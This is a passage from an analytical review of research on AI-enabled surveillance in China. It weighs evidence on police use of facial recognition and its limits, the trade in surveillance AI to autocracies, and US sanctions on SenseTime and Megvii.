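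| Autocracy 3.0 | AI that monitors and predicts behaviour, with rewards and penalties aimed at individuals | An open question, but in China perhaps a return to coercion with better tools |

AI defines a new stage in the first scheme, but in the second it is one tool of the existing stage and may contribute to the next mainly by making old-fashioned coercion cheaper. Yang also notes that 1.0 and 2.0 can coexist.

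The later scheme fits the evidence better. The 2023 article studies police purchases of software that improves their ability to identify people, something they have always done. It does not measure individually targeted rewards or penalties, an idea the authors take from theoretical work by the economist Jean Tirole. Pei traces China's emphasis on stopping trouble before it starts to the lessons the party drew from Tiananmen in 1989, long before modern facial recognition. Yang's survey does overstate the earlier findings in one respect, by presenting targeted arrests, crowd prediction and deterrence as ways the software works. The 2023 article had only anecdotes about how police use it.

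### Software, police officers and informants

If AI could replace the people who carry out repression, that would be a stronger reason to call it something new. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes this argument in a passage Truex quotes. Autocrats today depend on people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to how cruel most people are willing to be. An autocrat with powerful AI would not face those limits. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, worries about a nearer-term risk, that AI could help rulers find officials who leak, stall or refuse to cooperate.

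The best statistical evidence here is the fall in police hiring after departments buy facial recognition. Departments may have hired fewer people simply because they had spent the money on software, but the accompanying shift to desk jobs makes it more likely that the software is doing some of the work of patrol officers. However, the figures cover new recruits, not the size of the force, and the remaining work still needs people. Amodei's argument depends on whether those people have become more obedient, which the figures do not measure.

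Police payrolls also leave out most of the people who carry out surveillance. Pei estimates that between 9.8 and 15.4 million people serve as general informants, mostly unpaid, compared with about 2 million uniformed police. In an interview, *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (Cheung, 2024), he said that only about 3% of what these informants report concerns known enemies of the party. Officials use the rest to learn what is going on in society. Around politically sensitive dates, local authorities may assign five people to watch a single target. Hiring data could not show whether facial recognition had reduced or increased any of this labour.

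Pei also complains that most accounts of high-tech surveillance rely on procurement records, which show what police bought but not how they use it. The contract data in "AI-tocracy" have the same weakness, though Pei was not talking about that paper. Its weather test partly makes up for this by measuring results.

The finding that cameras seem to reduce unrest only alongside facial recognition is harder for Pei to explain. If the mere sight of surveillance kept people at home, cameras should work without the software. If informants did all the important work, the software should add little. The pattern suggests that the police had more video than they could watch, and that software which puts names to faces removed the bottleneck. That would be a large gain in efficiency, and enough of it could change what a state is able to attempt. (Pei himself thinks that technology makes the Chinese system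 much more powerful than East Germany's secret police.)

Newer systems may weaken his argument further. He told Cheung in 2024 that a mask or a hat could defeat facial recognition, but police in Datong have since sought cameras that also identify posture and clothing.

So far, though, AI often depends on human workers. China's "grid" system assigns an attendant to patrol each block of roughly 1,000 residents and report problems through an app. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes officials using AI to improve the flow of information between these workers and the government, and suggests that AI may mainly entrench sixty-year-old ideas about governance. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, expects greater change. He reports that AI is taking over the job of directing officers from command centres, and he predicts that robots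 will eventually arrest dissidents, though he thinks human unpredictability will remain the party's weak point.

### The cost of false alarms

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that prediction has limits that better technology will not remove. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a real threat to the regime, and a system correctly classifies 99% of threats and 99% of everyone else. In a city of a million people, it would catch 99 of the 100 threats but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about 1% of those flagged would be real threats. If the police raise the threshold to flag fewer innocent people, they miss more of the real threats.

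The arithmetic is right, but it does not support the claim that no amount of processing power can change the result. If the rate of false alarms fell from one in 100 to one in 10,000, about half of the people flagged would be real threats. Even the list in this example would give police a good start if they planned to check the names by other means, because it contains real opponents at almost 100 times the rate of the general population.

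Whether false alarms hurt the regime depends on who they harm. Pan argues that Chinese officials will accept many false positives to avoid missing one real threat, which makes sense if a single large protest can end a career. Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that resentment builds up until it explodes. Their main example is the covid health code, an app that gave each person a colour that determined where they could go. In 2022, officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest, but that was deliberate abuse, not a prediction error. Pan attributes the protests later that year to lockdowns, which had damaged daily life for a large share of the population. She doubts there will be much backlash if surveillance harms only a few people and most others credit it with reducing crime.

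Roberts pointed out to Truex that more accurate surveillance would catch fewer innocent people, and so might provoke less of the anger that has sometimes forced the Chinese government to retreat. Better AI could therefore help the regime in a way that the calibration argument overlooks.

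## What the research implies for sanctions and export controls

"AI-tocracy" ends with the worry that autocrats abroad will import Chinese facial recognition. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2022) had already outlined a study of that trade in *Exporting Autocracy via Trade in AI*, written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The full study, by the same four economists, is their most relevant research on sanctions and export controls, although it does not test either policy.

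### The trade in surveillance AI

Customs records have no category for AI, so the researchers built their own list of who sells it to whom. They started with 1,300 sources cited in a 2019 Carnegie Endowment report on AI surveillance, and confirmed that 313 described an AI deal between countries. They then searched the websites and press coverage of every firm in that report, and of others from a list of 2,878 in a financial database. Software flagged likely deals and research assistants checked them. The resulting list contains 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones.

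The introduction to the first version of *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) reports 201 Chinese export deals for facial-recognition AI, "almost double" the American 128. The data section gives 250 and 215, or 238 and 211 among the 100 largest economies, which reduces China's lead from 57% to 16% or less. The April 2025 draft keeps only these higher numbers, but they don't match the averages in its summary table, which imply about 190 Chinese deals and 160 American ones. China is ahead on every count, but "almost double" is probably wrong. Its lead in the number of countries it sells to is larger (83 against 57).

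The deals also vary in kind. In one, an Israeli company's "digital intelligence" helped Brazilian police seize drug smugglers' assets, which does not sound like facial recognition. The authors later renamed the category "surveillance AI", which fits better. They know the price of only about 5% of the deals, so a small contract counts as much as a city-wide system.

The April 2025 draft groups countries by their Polity score, a common rating of political institutions. Mature democracies average 18.2 import deals each, compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. Autocracies and weak democracies make more deals for Chinese exports, averaging 2.2 each compared with 1.6 for mature democracies, but fewer for American exports, averaging 0.8 compared with 2.4.

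Beraja and colleagues then find that, relative to other advanced products, China is 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. The standard error is 10 points, so the true figure could be much smaller or larger. American exports show no such bias. Chinese aid does not seem to explain the pattern, but the authors could not test whether Beijing subsidises these sales.

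They also find that surveillance AI is the only advanced technology for which China has this bias. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The main measure records only whether China sells a country any of a given product, and the other products are broad customs categories, one of which covers steam turbines. China probably sells most of these to nearly every large economy, which leaves little room for a bias. (The authors report that their main results also hold when they count deals.)

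Contracts with its own police may partly explain China's lead. In the 2023 article, Beraja and colleagues also compare the exports of firms with police contracts and firms with contracts from other agencies. They find that the police contractors were 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting. They call this effect large, because only 1% of the firms with such police contracts exported anything between 2014 and 2021. But if only 1% of a group exports, it can't be 3 points ahead of another group in a simple count of firms. The regression gives more weight to firms with many subsidiaries, which probably explains the mismatch and suggests that a few big corporate groups account for most of the effect. This is some evidence that police work at home leads to sales abroad, but it may not hold for a typical firm.

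The trade study is still a working paper. Kao (2025) listed it in November 2025 as "resubmission invited" at the *American Economic Review*, meaning the journal had asked for a revised version but had not accepted it. Kao's website showed the same status in May 2026.

### Unrest, imports and weaker elections

Autocracies and weak democracies are 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to make a surveillance AI deal with China in a year when unrest is one standard deviation higher. There is no such increase in mature democracies or in purchases from the United States. Yang and his coauthors read this as a sign that unrest causes the imports.

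That may be right, but the deals come in the same year as the unrest and are no more common in the two years after it. Annual data can't show which came first, and a large surveillance system presumably takes months to negotiate. The evidence that imports were not already rising is also thin. The April 2025 draft gives only one estimate from before the unrest, for two years earlier. The first version also gave one for the year immediately before, but it was too imprecise to be informative. "Unrest" is also broader here than in the study of Chinese prefectures, covering twelve of GDELT's twenty event types, including investigations and expressions of disapproval.

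The most alarming result is that elections deteriorated more in countries that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during years of high unrest. The researchers measured the quality of elections with an index built from a database that records, for example, whether the opposition could run and whether the government harassed it. Across 46 autocracies and weak democracies, the index fell by 0.53 to 0.70 more between 2005–2007 and the end of the 2010s where these imports were one standard deviation higher. That is a large difference, since the index has a standard deviation of about 0.6 among such countries. The result was not in the main text of the paper's first version, but Beraja and colleagues had added it by September 2023, when the abstract mentioned "declines in domestic institutional quality".

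The imports may not have caused the decline. A president determined to stay in power whatever the voters want might buy cameras, harass the opposition and turn away election monitors, all within a few years. Imports and bad elections would then occur together even if the cameras had no effect. The decline could also have come before the imports, because the researchers measure the change over a period that includes them.

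Two other findings in the draft fit this explanation. Imports of Chinese arms also rise in years of unrest, as they would if governments were cracking down by every available means. Imports of American surveillance AI are associated with a similar fall in the index (0.67 versus 0.56 for Chinese imports in the simplest comparison), although the estimate for American imports is less precise.

The authors agree, describing imports and institutional decline as "joint outcomes" of a move towards greater political control. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman made the same point in a 2024 commentary in the Taipei Times. Beraja had been less cautious when WIRED covered the first version of the paper. According to MIT News, he told WIRED's Will Knight that Chinese exports "may kind of flip" the buying countries "to become more autocratic". The main text of that version had no result on institutions.

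The draft has one result on whether regimes last. Among countries that imported an above-median amount of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, 1 of 21 later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 among the rest. The authors acknowledge that the sample is small. With only six transitions, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven almost one time in five (by Fisher's exact test, which the draft does not report). The commentary calls the evidence "suggestive", which somewhat overstates its strength.

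### What the United States has restricted

The US government has acted against SenseTime and Megvii, two of the best-known Chinese facial-recognition companies, in two ways. It first put them on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations subject to extra export restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) added 20 police bodies in Xinjiang and eight companies, including these two. The stated reason was their part in repression, mass detention and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. Anyone supplying them with items covered by US export rules now needs a licence, which officials refuse by default for most items.

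Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the blacklisting was meant to stop "our technologies" from being used against minorities, according to Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang*. The law firm Baker McKenzie wrote in *US Government Adds 28 Chinese Entities Associated with Human Rights Violations* that this was apparently the first time the bureau had listed companies over abuses that did not otherwise involve goods subject to US export rules.

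The second measure banned investment. On 10 December 2021 the U.S. Treasury (2021) put SenseTime on its list of companies in China's "military-industrial complex" because a subsidiary had developed software to determine people's ethnicity, particularly to identify Uyghurs. The Treasury added Megvii and seven other firms on 16 December (Seward & Kissel, 2021). It accused these eight of supporting biometric surveillance of minorities, according to Thompson Hine's *OFAC Identifies Eight Chinese Companies as Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies* (2021). Americans may not buy or sell the listed companies' publicly traded shares, or securities based on them.

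Neither company appears to have come off either list by late 2026. The Entity List is hard to leave because the committee in charge can add names by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove them.

The research cannot have influenced the 2019 decision, which came ten months before the first working paper. The investment bans came within weeks of the first version of "AI-tocracy", but there is no documented link between the research and the bans. The Treasury justified the bans by citing the treatment of minorities and did not mention protests or the effect of police contracts on innovation.

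These measures limit the components, software and capital the companies can get from the United States, but none of them stops SenseTime from selling a surveillance system to another country's police.

This distinction explains an apparent disagreement in Knight's WIRED article. Alexandra Seymour, a technology policy analyst, thought the trade study "bolsters the case" for limits. Yang replied that recent US restrictions "do nothing to change" China's ability to sell the tools it already has. He is right about existing tools, because a company does not need new American chips to sell software it has already written. Restrictions on supplies could still make the next generation of tools worse or more expensive, which Yang's reply does not rule out.

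### Whether sanctions could break the loop

The 2023 article does not test the effects of sanctions, and its data are badly suited to doing so. Its data on procurement contracts end in 2019, and the Entity List rule took effect on 9 October of that year, so at most the last three months of contracts come after the rule.

The loop described in "AI-tocracy" suggests where sanctions would be weak. Chinese police create the demand for the software, pay for it and supply the video that trains it, and foreign governments have little influence over any of this. "Data-intensive Innovation and the State" suggests that access to government data helps firms in its own right, and export controls cannot take that data away.

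Sanctions could still limit access to chips and capital. Chips probably matter less for facial recognition than for large language models, which need far more computing power. Controls on advanced chips might therefore do more to slow the newer systems that let police search footage by typing a description. After the Treasury announced its ban, SenseTime postponed its Hong Kong share sale but completed it before the end of the month, though the ban may have raised its cost of capital.

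Police could also switch suppliers. China has thousands of facial-recognition firms, while the 2019 rule named only eight companies, some of which specialise in other areas, such as speech recognition. Sanctions that weakened SenseTime and Megvii might mainly shift police contracts, and the data that comes with them, to lesser-known competitors. But the listed firms include some of the largest, and smaller ones may not be able to replace them quickly.

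In a Brookings policy brief, Peterson and Hoffman (2022) say it is unclear how well sanctions, export controls and investment bans are working, because the supply chains are so opaque. The existing measures seem unlikely to break the loop. They may still be worthwhile for the reason Ross gave, which is that a government can refuse to let its own companies contribute to repression in Xinjiang even if the repression continues without them. That argument doesn't depend on Yang's research.

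### Limits on what China can sell

Yang and his co-authors want governments to regulate trade in surveillance AI as they do trade in other products that harm people outside the transaction. They compare it to goods made with child labour, because some firms train the software on data that police collected for political repression, and to goods that pollute, because citizens of the importing country lose some of their freedom after the sale. Their third model is the regulation of technologies with both civilian and military uses.

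These models lead to different rules. A rule about training data would fall mainly on Chinese firms, but inspectors would struggle to establish which videos had trained an algorithm. A rule about use would apply to sellers from any country, but the government buying the system is often the one that intends to misuse it. An importing country can turn away polluting goods to protect its own people, but an autocrat buying surveillance systems has no wish to keep them out. Exporting countries would therefore have to enforce the rule, and China has little reason to join them. The authors recognise that countries must be able to "credibly commit" to enforcement, but they do not explain how China would.

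Democracies have some influence as customers. They account for about 40% of Chinese deals based on the averages in the April 2025 draft, and about half according to the commentary. If they refused to buy from companies that work on political repression, those companies would lose a large part of their foreign business. The trade study does not estimate the effect of such a boycott, and the companies would keep their Chinese police contracts.

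Technical standards are another option. Peterson and Hoffman call them a "major remaining vacuum" because only Chinese companies have proposed facial-recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Many countries adopt these standards quickly. Democracies could propose alternatives without China's agreement, although a better standard would not stop a determined autocrat.

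An obvious objection to focusing on China is that the United States is the second-largest exporter. About a quarter of its deals are with autocracies and weak democracies, and the authors reproduce an American company's press release about a sale to Kuwait. For "smart city" systems, the kind most clearly meant for governments, Germany comes second, with 124 deals to China's 158. The Entity List does not address these exports, because it restricts supplies to the listed Chinese organisations. Of the 23 American firms in the data, only IBM, Microsoft and Google had announced limits of their own.

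If Chinese firms stopped selling, some of their customers would probably turn to American, German or Israeli ones. The authors accept that governments seeking more control can buy from several countries. But American systems may not be a full substitute, since purchases from China rise in years of unrest, but purchases from the United States do not. The study cannot show how many buyers would switch, because China kept selling throughout the period it covers. Still, its results support rules based on who is buying more than rules that single out Chinese sellers.
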